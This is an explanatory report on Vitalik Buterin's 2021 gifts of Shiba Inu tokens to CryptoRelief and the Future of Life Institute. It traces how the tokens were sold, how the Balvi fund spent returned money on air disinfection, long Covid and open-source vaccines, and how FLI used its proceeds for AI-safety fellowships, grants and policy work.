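# Balvi and the Future of Life Institute: Vitalik Buterin's two large gifts from Shiba Inu tokens

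## How Buterin came to give away the Shiba Inu tokens in 2021

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in sync without a central owner. Ethereum's ledger can also run programs, and its currency is ether (ETH). According to Fortune (2022), Buterin co-founded Bitcoin Magazine at 18 and became its head writer. In May 2021 he destroyed most of his Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens and gave away nearly all the rest. The creator of SHIB, a dog-themed cryptocurrency, had sent him the tokens unasked. They were worth about $8.5 billion at market prices on the days he moved them.

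Two organisations received most of what Buterin gave. CryptoRelief was a Covid relief fund for India that Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the Polygon blockchain network, started in April 2021, when the country was heading for about 380,000 confirmed cases and 4,000 deaths a day. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its main concern is existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. CryptoRelief later returned part of its money to Buterin for Balvi, his fund for open-source work against pandemics. In 2026 he publicly criticised FLI. He made both gifts within a few days, under stress and with no idea what the tokens would fetch, and any inference about his priorities should take that into account.

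### Why SHIB's creator sent him half the supply

An anonymous person or group using the name Ryoshi launched SHIB in August 2020 as an imitation of Dogecoin, an older joke currency. Ryoshi issued one quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), put half of them on the automated exchange Uniswap and sent the other half to Buterin. Ryoshi gave a reason in a "woofpaper", a joke version of the white papers that cryptocurrency projects publish. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes it: "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi wrote that SHIB would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not "rug us", meaning sell his tokens and leave everyone else with the losses.

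Giving Buterin half the supply helped SHIB's promoters in two ways. Anyone can look up what a known Ethereum address holds, so the promoters could associate the coin with him without his consent. The gift also kept those tokens off the market as long as he didn't move them, and some holders came to think of his wallet as a "burn address", an address nobody has the key to. Later that year, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Fortune (2021) listed the gift among the things that "captivate speculators", along with the limited supply, the tiny unit price and well-timed tweets.

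Another project had already tried this trick on Buterin. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vitalik Buterin* episode, released a few weeks after the donations, he said that a project called Tellor put about $50,000 worth of its tokens into his wallet in late 2020. Its supporters then announced on Twitter that he was a supporter too. He sold the tokens publicly as soon as he noticed. SHIB's creator, deliberately or by luck, had chosen a wallet from which Buterin could not easily sell.

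### Getting at the wallet

Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a number of about 80 digits, controls the money in it. The SHIB was in a "cold" wallet, which keeps the key on paper or on a machine that never connects to the internet. This is much safer than a "hot" wallet, which keeps the key on a phone or computer in daily use, but much less convenient. The laptop for Buterin's cold wallet was in Canada. As a backup, he had written down two numbers that added up to the private key, each on its own piece of paper. He carried one, but the other was also in Canada, and Covid travel restrictions kept him from going there.

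For months this hardly mattered. In the spring of 2021, large exchanges such as Binance began to list SHIB, and on 10 May it reached a record price of $0.00003791, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). Buterin realised that he held billions of dollars on paper and decided that it would be a waste to let them go. He called his family and had them read out their number, typed it into a new laptop from a Target store, and added his own number to get the key.

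The same wallet also held 325,000 ether of his own, worth more than $1 billion at that month's prices. Exposing the wallet's key would put that ether at risk, so he moved it first. He spent two days setting up a "multi-sig" wallet, which pays out only when several people sign, and checked part of its code himself because he feared that a bug or mistake would lose all the ether. He then copied the key to his everyday computer and started dealing with the dog tokens.

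### The transactions of May 2021

He started by selling some of the dog tokens for ether and giving ether to charities. The largest of these gifts, 13,292 ether, went to GiveWell, which researches and recommends cost-effective charities, mostly in global health. It was worth about $48 million at that week's price of about $3,600 per ether. Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story* gives the figure as $67 million, evidently in Australian dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, received 1,050 ether, and the Charter Cities Institute received 500. The Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on extending life, received 1,000 ether and a batch of newer cryptocurrencies, which brought the paper value of its gift to about $330 million. Buterin had these other coins because SHIB's creator and others had sent him dog coins.

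On 12 May, Buterin announced that he had given CryptoRelief just over 50 trillion SHIB, some other meme tokens and 500 ether, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion. Until then, the fund had handed out about $1.4 million worth of supplies. The price of SHIB fell by a third on the news. Some holders angrily criticized him on Reddit, but he told Fridman that for every complaint, he saw about ten people who were pleased that their gambling had done some good.

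Late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin sent more than 410 trillion SHIB, then worth $6.7 billion, to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. The Independent's *Shiba Inu coin* article reproduces much of the note he attached to a transaction that day. He wrote that he was destroying 90% of "the remaining shiba tokens" and would send the other 10% to a charity he had yet to choose, which would share CryptoRelief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life, "but with a more long-term orientation". He explained that he would have had to move the coins eventually for security and that people would read meaning into any move, so he might as well do the useful thing immediately. He also asked future projects not to send him coins: "I don't *want* to be a locus of power of that kind."

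FLI was the charity with the longer view. It received its SHIB later that month, at a market value of about $665 million. Buterin did not name FLI at the time. When Fridman asked him about the donations, he mentioned a second group that had "got another batch" and left the group to identify itself.

### Ninety per cent destroyed, or the remainder split in half?

Accounts of the episode disagree partly because of that silence. Fridman said that Buterin had destroyed 90% of his SHIB and given the other 10% to CryptoRelief, the Indian fund. Haig repeated this version a year later in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. Neither account mentions FLI. In 2026, Buterin said that he had split the remainder equally between CryptoRelief and FLI.

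Buterin destroyed 90% of the Shiba Inu tokens still in his wallet on 16 May, after CryptoRelief's tokens had left it. If the 410 trillion he destroyed was 90%, the wallet had held about 456 trillion, and about 46 trillion remained. Adding CryptoRelief's 50 trillion to the 456 trillion gives 506 trillion, roughly half of the quadrillion that Ryoshi issued.

| | SHIB (trillions) | Share of his holding | Market value when he acted |
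|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief, 12 May | 50 | about 10% | $1.2 billion (with the other tokens and ether) |
| Destroyed, 16 May | 410 | about 81% | $6.7 billion |
| FLI, later in May | about 46 (inferred) | about 9% | $665 million |

The inferred figure for FLI is probably about right, because it implies a price of just over $0.000014 per token, close to the $0.000016 CoinDesk gave on 17 May. The shares also match Buterin's statement to Fridman that he had donated 20% and "dumped" 80%.

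The 2026 description is accurate about the proportions but loose about the order. The two charities received nearly equal numbers of tokens, though not equal value, because the price had dropped between the two transfers. Buterin does not seem to have planned to divide a sum between Indian Covid relief and existential risk. He had not chosen the second recipient when he made the first gift, and the second gift was a tenth of the tokens he had left.

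### What the tokens were worth

All the large figures so far are book values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the current market price, whether or not anyone could sell at that price. The realised value is the money a recipient gets by selling. The two can be very different for a thinly traded token. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the SHIB market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens, and that the fund should sell slowly and carefully to avoid a panic.

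An invented example gives a sense of the scale. An automated exchange pool of the Uniswap type holds two assets, here $20 million in cash and a stock of tokens that is also worth $20 million at the going price. The pool trades by a fixed rule: the amount of cash multiplied by the number of tokens must stay the same. Now someone sells, all at once, tokens with a book value of $500 million. That is 25 times the pool's own stock, so the pool ends up with 26 times as many tokens as before, and by the rule its cash must fall to one twenty-sixth of $20 million. Ignoring fees, the seller receives the difference:

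$20 million × 25/26 ≈ $19.2 million

This is under 4% of book value, and the token's price in the pool has fallen by a factor of 676. A seller with $1 billion worth of tokens would get less than $0.4 million extra, because the pool has almost no cash left.

Patience changes the result. Suppose the same seller offers only $5 million worth at a time. By the same rule each sale brings in $4 million. If new buyers then spend $4 million in the pool and carry those tokens away, cash and price return to where they began, and the seller can repeat the exercise. A hundred rounds bring in $400 million. The catch is that $400 million of new money has to turn up, and the craze has to last long enough for it to do so. (A real seller can also go beyond a single pool, to the big exchanges or to private buyers.)

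Buterin did not expect the craze to last. He has said that he thought FLI would get only $10–25 million. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he said he had assumed that the coins would "totally crash and burn" and that CryptoRelief could cash out perhaps $25 million at most. Crypto was in a bubble, and prices could have dropped 90% the next day. He told Fridman that he was guessing and did not know whether the market would collapse after $1 million of sales, after $10 million, or not until $200 million.

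The guess was reasonable for a quick sale into a thin market. It also helps explain why Buterin destroyed 410 trillion tokens. He expected $1.2 billion of SHIB to yield at most $25 million, so he would not have expected much from another $6.7 billion. But CryptoRelief did not sell hurriedly into one pool, and it raised 470 million USDC (a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one US dollar), about 39% of the book value and nearly nineteen times his upper guess. FLI also did far better than he had expected. Within weeks he told Fridman that he was impressed by what the charities had raised, and that he could probably have done better himself by talking to traders first. He did not much regret the haste, because he had made many of the donations only days before a general crash in crypto prices.

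### Did effective altruists persuade him?

Some of the credit may belong to people who lobbied Buterin. They came from online investing groups within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In the days before the donations, members of these groups noticed the tokens in his wallet and discussed in Facebook threads how to get him to sell them for charity. Several tried to reach him, some directly and some through people who knew him better. He made his first gifts less than two days after the threads went up. One person involved said the group might well have had some influence but could not be sure, and another did not know how much difference the messages had made.

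The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Buterin said he spent two days on the new wallet before he could access the SHIB, so he had probably decided by about the time the threads appeared. He was also already familiar with the idea, having sold half of his Dogecoin for $4.3 million earlier in 2021 and given the proceeds to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. When he described the SHIB decision to Fridman and to 80,000 Hours, he attributed it to the sums involved, the emergency in India and the bubble, and did not mention anyone approaching him.

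Buterin could have chosen GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute without outside advice. They are what an effective altruist would have suggested, and he told 80,000 Hours that he "fully identified" as one at the time, having picked up the ideas from GiveWell and from blogs such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. A message from the investing groups may have led him to give sooner or to add a recipient, but there is no good evidence that it did more. He remembers the gifts as "a pretty broad spray across a bunch of things", with global public health taking the largest share.

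## Balvi: Covid relief money turned into an open-source biodefence fund

CryptoRelief raised nearly $11 million from other donors, and the sale of Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens brought in more than forty times that. By early 2023 CryptoRelief had given $58 million to charities and sent $100 million back to Buterin. Most of the rest was unspent. Buterin put the $100 million into Balvi, a fund he co-founded in January 2022 to pay for high-risk, open-source work on Covid. Balvi later widened its aims to include future pandemics.

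### What CryptoRelief raised and spent

Wintermute, a British trading firm, sold the SHIB for CryptoRelief at cost, in batches across several exchanges. Its chief executive thought it could recover about half of the paper value at best. The sale raised $463.9 million in USDC, according to DL News' early 2023 investigation *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*. The slightly higher figure of 470 million USDC sometimes given for the gift may include the ether and other tokens that Buterin sent with the SHIB.

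The investigation gives enough figures to check whether the money adds up:

| Item | $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Buterin's SHIB | 463.9 | collected |
| Other donations | about 11 | collected |
| Grants to 60 organisations, April 2021 to July 2022 | 58 | spent |
| Returned to Buterin, January 2022 | 100 | transferred |
| Bank account in Puerto Rico, February 2023 | 40.9 | balance |
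| Cryptocurrency wallets, early 2023 | 274 | balance |

The fund collected about $475 million, and the other four rows add up to about $473 million. Fees, running costs or rounding could account for the difference.

Other published figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. DL News calculated that only 6% of the money had reached charities, but it based this on the $1 billion book value, which the fund never had. Charities had received 12% of what the fund collected. In June 2023, Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* put the fund's spending at "hundreds of millions of dollars", which can only be right if it includes the money sent to Buterin.

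The largest grant was $15 million to Unicef for vaccinations, and the smallest was $16,700 to a disability charity in Tamil Nadu for ration kits. A rural charity in Dungarpur, in north-west India, received $51,800, a third of its annual budget, and spent it on generators and oxygen equipment. Its founder, Devilal Vyas, told DL News that the donation helped save at least 20 lives. Reporters traced 57 of the 60 recipients, and all 57 confirmed they had received their money.

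CryptoRelief distributed the money slowly, though. Two months after Buterin's gift, it had paid out about $20 million, according to NDTV, and Nailwal was already talking about preparing for the next wave. The total reached $58 million a year later, and the fund then made no more grants for at least six months.

Indian law caused part of the delay. Under the Foreign Contribution Regulation Act, most Indian charities need a licence to receive money from abroad, and CryptoRelief could not spend its cryptocurrency in India. Nailwal therefore registered a company in the United Arab Emirates. The company converted USDC into dollars, kept them in the Puerto Rican bank account and paid Indian charities that had the licence. Nailwal told NDTV that he was also cautious because he wanted the money to reach the grass roots.

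DL News also found that $1.5 million of the fund's money had passed through a wallet belonging to Alameda Research, the trading firm connected to the failed exchange FTX. Nailwal replied that he did not think the fund had ever worked with Alameda directly. A colleague said that most firms that turned crypto into cash used Alameda, which had a good reputation then. The transfers were made on 28 and 30 April 2021, two weeks before Buterin sent his SHIB, so the money came from other donors or from an earlier, much smaller gift by Buterin.

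In July 2021 Nailwal planned to hire a well-known audit firm, but in February 2023 the fund was still in talks with auditors. It later commissioned the accounting firm PwC to review the Emirati company. CryptoRelief's *Due Diligence*, a summary of the review, reports no significant problems or signs of wrongdoing. PwC, which worked from documents and interviews that the fund provided, recommended more formal accounting, stronger internal controls and a move to another country. The review is decent evidence against fraud, but it doesn't address the complaint that the fund had spent 12% of its money on relief almost two years after the emergency.

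### Why $190 million went back to Buterin

Nailwal and Buterin announced the first return in January 2022. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* quotes both men's reasons. Nailwal wrote that as an Indian citizen he had to be "extra cautious" about every project, whereas Buterin, "a non-Indian", could quickly fund projects with high risks and rewards. Buterin said he would complement CryptoRelief's work with "higher-risk higher-reward covid science and relief projects worldwide".

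The law made it hard for Nailwal to spend the money quickly in India, but it did not require anyone to spend it elsewhere. That choice reflects what Buterin wanted to fund. By early 2023 Buterin had named only two Indian recipients of Balvi money, a maker of air filters, which got $1 million, and a maker of Covid tests. Anyone who thought of the SHIB as India's money could reasonably object, though Buterin had already said in his announcement that Balvi's bets would be global and would benefit "Indians and non-Indians". A vaccine or a better air filter that worked would be useful in India wherever the research took place.

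In June 2023 Nailwal announced that another $90 million from the SHIB donation would go to Buterin, who said he would add $10 million of his own. Some reports give the total of $100 million, which is easy to confuse with the $100 million of 2022. CryptoRelief had about $315 million in its bank account and wallets in early 2023, so it should have had about $225 million left after this transfer. This fits Haig's report that it still held more than $200 million for projects in India. Nailwal had said in January, hours after answering questions from DL News, that the remaining money would go to "upgrading healthcare in India".

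The two returns total $190 million, which is 40% of everything CryptoRelief had collected and more than three times what it had given to charities by early 2023.

### How Balvi chooses its grants

Buterin gave the SHIB for Covid relief in India before Balvi existed, and the move towards biodefence (protection against natural or engineered disease) came in stages. The January 2022 announcement was about Covid science and relief, with vaccines, ventilation, air filters and testing as examples. When Buterin named the first grants in May 2022, he still called Balvi a "moonshot anti-covid effort" (tweet reproduced in Benzinga, 2022), but he also wrote about the future of biodefence in general. By June 2023 he was describing pandemics beyond Covid as a large risk for the rest of the century.

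Buterin said at the start that he would "personally deploy these funds with the help of science advisors". He did not name the advisers or say what would happen if they disagreed with him. One grantee told DL News that volunteers based in Singapore ran the fund. Legally, it is a Singapore company, Balvi Pte Ltd, which trades as the Balvi Filantropic Fund. Patient-Led Research Collaborative's *Balvi Funding Press Release* (2022) calls Balvi a "direct giving fund" for questions that traditional funders often overlook.

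Buterin also published the address of Balvi's wallet, so anyone can see the amount and receiving address of each payment, but not the recipient's name or the payment's purpose. When DL News checked in early 2023, less than $4 million of the original $100 million remained, and the grants Buterin had declared on Twitter came to $38.4 million. About $58 million had left the wallet without a public explanation from him. The money may well have gone to good projects. Some recipients announce their own grants, and a fund can move money to another account before spending it. Buterin did not respond to DL News' request for comment.

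Neither Blockworks nor Haig reported whether the later $90 million would go to Balvi or to Kanro, another science fund that Buterin set up. Kanro was making grants in the same field by November 2023.

Balvi's most distinctive condition is that its grantees share their work. When Balvi gave the University of California San Diego $15 million, the university agreed to publish the research in open-access journals and put reports and data online, according to Times of San Diego (2023). The university will also place the intellectual property in any research equipment developed with the money in the public domain, so other groups could copy the equipment. The condition is somewhat flexible, since Haig reported that projects supported in the 2023 round would have to open-source as much of their research as was viable.

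### Clean air and long Covid

The San Diego gift, announced in March 2023, created the Meta-Institute for Airborne Disease in a Changing Climate. It studies how germs and pollutants travel through the air and affect health. CAICE, an aerosol research centre at the university, names the institute's co-directors as Kim Prather, an atmospheric chemist, and Rommie Amaro, who builds computer models of molecules. Amaro's group has kept working on the subject. *Condensate-Like Organization in Respiratory Aerosols Modulates the Dynamics of an Airborne Virus* (Wauer, Calvó-Tusell and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Amaro has other support, so a paper from the group does not necessarily result from Balvi's gift.

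Buterin has compared clean indoor air to the clean water that stopped cholera. Germicidal ultraviolet light is one way to clean indoor air, because it inactivates viruses and bacteria. Balvi gave the University of Maryland $9.4 million to study this method, as reported in *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* (Blake, 2022). Donald Milton, an expert on how respiratory viruses pass between people, leads the project. The hope is that lamps could clear a room of viruses faster than ventilation and filters can, and be affordable for ordinary buildings.

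In January 2026 Milton's laboratory published an experiment that shows how hard this is to prove. The researchers put five people with flu and 11 healthy volunteers together on a sealed floor of a Baltimore hotel, in two groups, and had them talk, dance, do yoga and pass objects around. Nobody caught flu. Maryland Today's *As Flu Spreads, UMD Study Shows What Can Stop It* reports that the team attributed this to the infected people rarely coughing and to a heater and dehumidifier that kept mixing the air, which diluted the virus. The article does not credit Balvi with funding the study, and the study did not test ultraviolet lamps. To show that lamps prevent infection, a trial would need a setting where some people get infected without them.

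Balvi also supported two smaller ultraviolet projects. One of its first grants went to an open-source design for virus-killing lamps. *ETH Founder Buterin’s $100 Mln Shiba Inu Fund Backs Anti-COVID Efforts* (Kumar, 2022) reported that the project had sent kits to three countries. Balvi also helped pay for a published hospital study by Herrera, Roca and colleagues. *Performance of an Autonomous Sanitary Sterilisation Ultraviolet Machine (ASSUM) on terminal disinfection* evaluated a self-operating machine in operating theatres and intensive-care rooms. Neither project shows that ultraviolet light in ordinary buildings would make fewer people ill.

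Some of Balvi's earliest money went to research on long Covid, the symptoms that can last for months or years after an infection. In April 2022 the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of patients who do research, announced $3 million from Balvi and planned to put $2 million of it into a patient-led biomedical research fund. Balvi then gave $15 million to the PolyBio Research Foundation, as Solve M.E.'s *$15 Million Long Covid Research Venture Has Roots in Solve M.E* describes. PolyBio's main hypothesis is that the virus stays in some patients' tissue and keeps causing damage there. PolyBio received a second $15 million in November 2023, but this came from Kanro and does not count towards Balvi's total.

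PolyBio Research Foundation (2023) announced the second gift and reported that the virus can persist in long Covid patients' tissue for months or years. Its chief scientist said the mechanisms behind the illness "are not a mystery", and Buterin agreed that the research strongly suggested persistent virus was the underlying cause. But virus found in patients' tissue may not be causing their symptoms. It could be harmless debris or a side effect of some other problem. The best test is to give patients a drug that clears the virus and see whether they recover, and PolyBio planned to do this with cheap generic drugs. In February 2024 it passed $2.6 million to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Mount Sinai (2024) said the money would support two clinical trials, free medical education and cleaner air at its clinic.

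PolyBio was still looking for treatments in 2026. That April, PolyBio Research Foundation's *Park-Pagliuca Fund Donates $10 Million to PolyBio Long COVID Cure Initiative* (2026) announced $10 million from another donor to turn academic findings into diagnostic tests, faster trials and therapies. Buterin's early money helped build a research programme that other donors now want to support. That is a real achievement for a high-risk grant, but the programme has not yet produced a proven treatment.

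### Two open-source vaccines

RaDVaC, the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, received $2.5 million in Balvi's first round. It develops vaccines that people can give themselves and publishes the designs, so that poorer countries don't have to wait for a large manufacturer. Before the Balvi grant, two staff members, Alex and Preston, wrote on the forum LessWrong that a small but statistically adequate trial in the Bahamas would cost around $10 million. Balvi's grant was enough to continue research, but it would have covered only a quarter of that trial, so RaDVaC would have needed other donors to find out whether a vaccine worked in people.

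PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, has got further. Its founder, Soham Sankaran, is a computer scientist who had little training in biology. He credits $100,000 from the Gates Foundation and early support from Buterin and Balvi, when every Indian investor he approached turned him down. *PopVax Goes Clinical* (Sankaran, 2026) does not give the size of Balvi's contribution.

PopVax's Covid vaccine, PVX-001, combines two existing technologies, virus-like particles and messenger RNA. Virus-like particles, used in vaccines such as the HPV vaccine Gardasil, are tiny balls that display many copies of a viral protein. The repetition provokes a stronger and often broader antibody response, but the particles are slow to make, and Gardasil 9 can take four years to produce. PopVax instead injects messenger RNA carrying instructions that the recipient's own cells use to make the protein. The copies then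 assemble themselves into particles that display the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. PopVax says it can produce the RNA vaccine in a week.

Sankaran reports that in mice, a vaccine of this design produced more than 20 times as many neutralising antibodies as the same dose of RNA with the sequence of an approved Covid vaccine. Although PopVax had based the vaccine on the original virus, it also produced antibodies against the Gamma, Lambda and Omicron BA.1 variants, which the comparison RNA did not. These are the company's own results, and BA.1 dates from 2021. They make a broadly protective vaccine plausible, but many vaccines that work well in mice work less well in people.

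In March 2026, Buterin was already presenting PVX-001 as a success for d/acc, his programme of speeding up defensive technologies, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. The first two volunteers received their doses in Melbourne on 31 August. The Phase I trial is to include 36 healthy adults. By 6 October, 14 had received the vaccine, with no serious adverse events.

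This is encouraging but weak evidence so far. If a vaccine caused serious harm in 19% of people, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in a group of 14. Even among the full 36, a harm that affects one person in a hundred could easily fail to appear. The trial will also measure antibodies against several variants, which should show whether the breadth seen in mice carries over to people. The trial is much too small to show whether the vaccine prevents Covid, so PopVax would need larger trials for that. Sankaran has promised to make PVX-001 open-source after Phase I, so other manufacturers still have to wait for the design.

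## The Future of Life Institute: what the gift raised and what it paid for

FLI was tiny when Buterin's tokens arrived. The physicist Max Tegmark had founded it with four others. Its best-known donor was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015 for what FLI calls the world's first academic grants programme in AI safety. Musk probably paid in instalments, because the tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show only $2.1 million of contributions in 2015 and $10.4 million from all donors over the four years to 2018. In 2020 FLI raised $482,000, spent slightly less and paid none of its officers. Its income over its first seven years totalled $13.5 million.

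The gift turned the Future of Life Institute (FLI) into a professional organisation. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), Tegmark and the executive director, Anthony Aguirre, describe the FLI of early 2021 as "small and largely volunteer-run". By the end of 2022 it had 19 staff besides Aguirre, with people working on policy in Europe and the United States.

By Buterin's account, FLI had shown him a plan that covered AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In 2026 he complained that it had moved from this broad agenda to political advocacy about AI. But nothing obliged FLI to follow the plan. Its *Finances* page calls the gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". On its 2021 balance sheet, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, FLI also classed all of its $537.1 million in net assets as free of donor restrictions. FLI's five directors,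 including Tegmark and the donor Jaan Tallinn, oversee its policy positions.

### $665.8 million or $500 million?

Both figures are cited as the size of the gift. The larger is the book value, which FLI reported for 2021 as $665,882,523 in non-cash contributions. The smaller is Buterin's own figure for what FLI got by selling the tokens, as reported in BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. It is at least twenty times what he had expected.

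The tax filings make it possible to check his figure roughly. In 2021 FLI sold assets for $123.6 million less than their recorded value. If those were all of the tokens, it obtained about $542 million. However, FLI still had $123.9 million of unspecified "other assets" at the end of that year, and some or all of this may have been unsold cryptocurrency. In 2022 it lost another $90 million on sales. If every dollar of that loss came from tokens, the total falls to about $452 million:

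$665.9 million − $123.6 million − $90.0 million ≈ $452 million

The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because FLI had put much of the money into other investments by then, and 2022 was a bad year for those too. A figure near $500 million is therefore quite believable, and it is close to the $464 million that CryptoRelief made from slightly more tokens.

FLI seems to have sold most of its tokens in 2021. At the end of that year it held $78 million in cash and $335 million in securities, and it had no other donor who could have supplied such sums. A year later, its digital assets were worth $28,400, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The filings give only yearly totals, not the prices of individual sales.

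FLI could not give away all of the proceeds because its investments lost $150.8 million in 2022, both on investments it sold and on those it still held. That loss was more than ten times what FLI had raised before Buterin's gift.

### Where FLI sent the money in 2022

In the same year FLI granted $372.7 million to other charities and ended the year with net assets of only $11.6 million. Most of the money that has a named recipient went to two new organisations with close ties to FLI. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, gives the sums but dates them 2025. The recipients' own filings place the two big ones in 2022, and Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, a similar database, counts five grants in that year. The best reconstruction is:

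| Recipient | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.6 |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.0 |
| Three smaller grants, for news, biodiversity and an AI fellowship | 4.2 |
| No recipient in the lists | about 181 |
| Total | 372.7 |

The Lightcone Foundation (no relation to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong) works as an endowment. Its stated purpose in the 2022 filing on Siviq is to support the mission of the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. The Future of Life Foundation helps set up new organisations that work on FLI's concerns. Aguirre sits on both boards.

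Almost half of the 2022 total remains unexplained. One possible explanation is a donor-advised fund, an account at a host charity where the donor recommends grants and the host pays them. FLI has probably used one. Its annual reports list each grant as an "amount recommended", the usual wording for such funds, and none of the 16 grants in its 2023 report appears in the lists drawn from its tax filings. The most likely host is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many donor-advised funds. FLI gave it $10 million in 2021 for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", and Lightcone has given it another $20.75 million, according to Kindora. These gifts would easily cover the 16 grants, which came to $8.6 million, but not $181 million, and nothing in the accounts connects that larger sum to any donor-advised fund.

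Another incorrect claim, based on Longterm Wiki's *Future Of Life Foundation* page, is that FLI gave the foundation $58.8 million: $25.0 million in 2022, $15.7 million in 2023 and $18.1 million in 2024. The 2022 figure is right, since the foundation's filing on Cause IQ shows it received $25,025,000 that year. The other two cannot be right, because the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* put its grants to all charities at $9.2 million for 2023 and $7.3 million for 2024. The wiki's checkers marked the 2023 transfer as unverifiable. FLI did not send the other $33.8 million, though the foundation may have received it from somebody else.

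### Who pays for FLI now

Lightcone provides nearly all of FLI's funding. It gave $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and, according to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, $45.2 million that year. All other donors combined gave about $625,000, $87,000 and $37,000 in those three years. FLI had $4.3 million of its own at the end of 2025, so its balance sheet alone would make it look short of reserves. Lightcone had assets of about $174 million in its latest filing on Kindora.

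Lightcone's income in 2022 was $163.3 million, almost exactly what FLI gave it, and outside donors have contributed about 1% of FLI's income since 2023. Nearly all of FLI's work since then must therefore have been funded by Buterin's tokens or by returns on the proceeds, though only a few programmes are explicitly credited to him. Lightcone may have found other donors since 2022, which would weaken this inference for the most recent spending.

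### Research grants and fellowships

The first of those was a grants programme worth $25 million over several years, for work that directly reduces existential risk. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, announced it on 2 July, within weeks of the gift, and credited Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". If the tokens had fetched only what Buterin expected, this programme would have used up the entire gift.

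Part of the programme became the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety. FLI uses "AI existential safety" to mean research into how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, and technical work that could make such a catastrophe very unlikely. Doctoral fellows get tuition, a stipend and a research budget for five years. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced the first class of eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, whom a panel of 25 outside academics had chosen from almost 100 applicants. The second class, in 2023, added three doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, bringing the total to 13 fellows. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022) also linked the fellowships to the SHIB tokens.

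Thirteen people is not many for a gift of this size, but the field was small, and a doctoral fellowship can shape what someone works on for decades. It also leaves the fellow fairly free to choose a research direction, so FLI did not need to know in 2022 which direction would matter in 2027.

The larger grants went to organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 of them, and by its descriptions a little over half of the money, about $4.6 million, was for technical research on AI safety:

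| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $1,858,000 | safety research too big for universities and unprofitable for companies |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,401,000 | tests of whether advanced models have dangerous abilities |
| Redwood Research | $500,000 | theoretical and applied work on alignment |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $481,000 | support for a Berkeley centre working on provably beneficial AI |
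| Ought | $358,000 | methods for supervising a model's reasoning as well as its answers |

The Alignment Research Center's grant was arguably the most useful of these. It supported a new team that wanted to measure how close models were to being dangerous, so that laboratories could make commitments tied to the results. That team later became METR, now one of the main independent evaluators of AI models, and FLI shares the credit with the team's other funders. Most of the remaining 2023 money went to policy institutes and university programmes, such as $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and $600,000 for a programme at Berkeley that trains graduate students in AI policy.

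The mix was different in 2024. Grantable lists 12 grants worth $6.3 million, and only one, $365,000 for the same Berkeley centre, was clearly for technical AI safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence received $1.5 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risk. Another $2.5 million went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to a mix of groups and projects, including Encode, which campaigns on AI policy; The Elders, a group of former statesmen; and research on nuclear war. FLI may also have paid for other projects through a donor-advised fund, so these grants don't prove that it had cut technical research by that much.

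FLI did more to carry out its original plan on nuclear weapons than on biotechnology. In 2022 it organised an open letter against nuclear escalation, which more than a thousand people signed, and gave its annual award to scientists who had developed the theory of nuclear winter. It then committed millions of dollars over three years to research on urban fires, crops and food supply after a nuclear war. None of the grants named in its reports or tax lists for 2021 to 2024 was specifically for protection against pandemics or engineered disease. The closest was $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, which sequences and stores the genomes of living species to conserve them. Some of the general institutes that FLI supported do study biological risks, but judging by the named grants, biodefence was a minor concern.

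### From the EU AI Act to the Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI had worked on AI policy since 2017, and the gift allowed it to do much more. In 2021 it made three grants to organisations, including $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy about the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. In January 2022 FLI joined the German parliament's register of lobbyists (German Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

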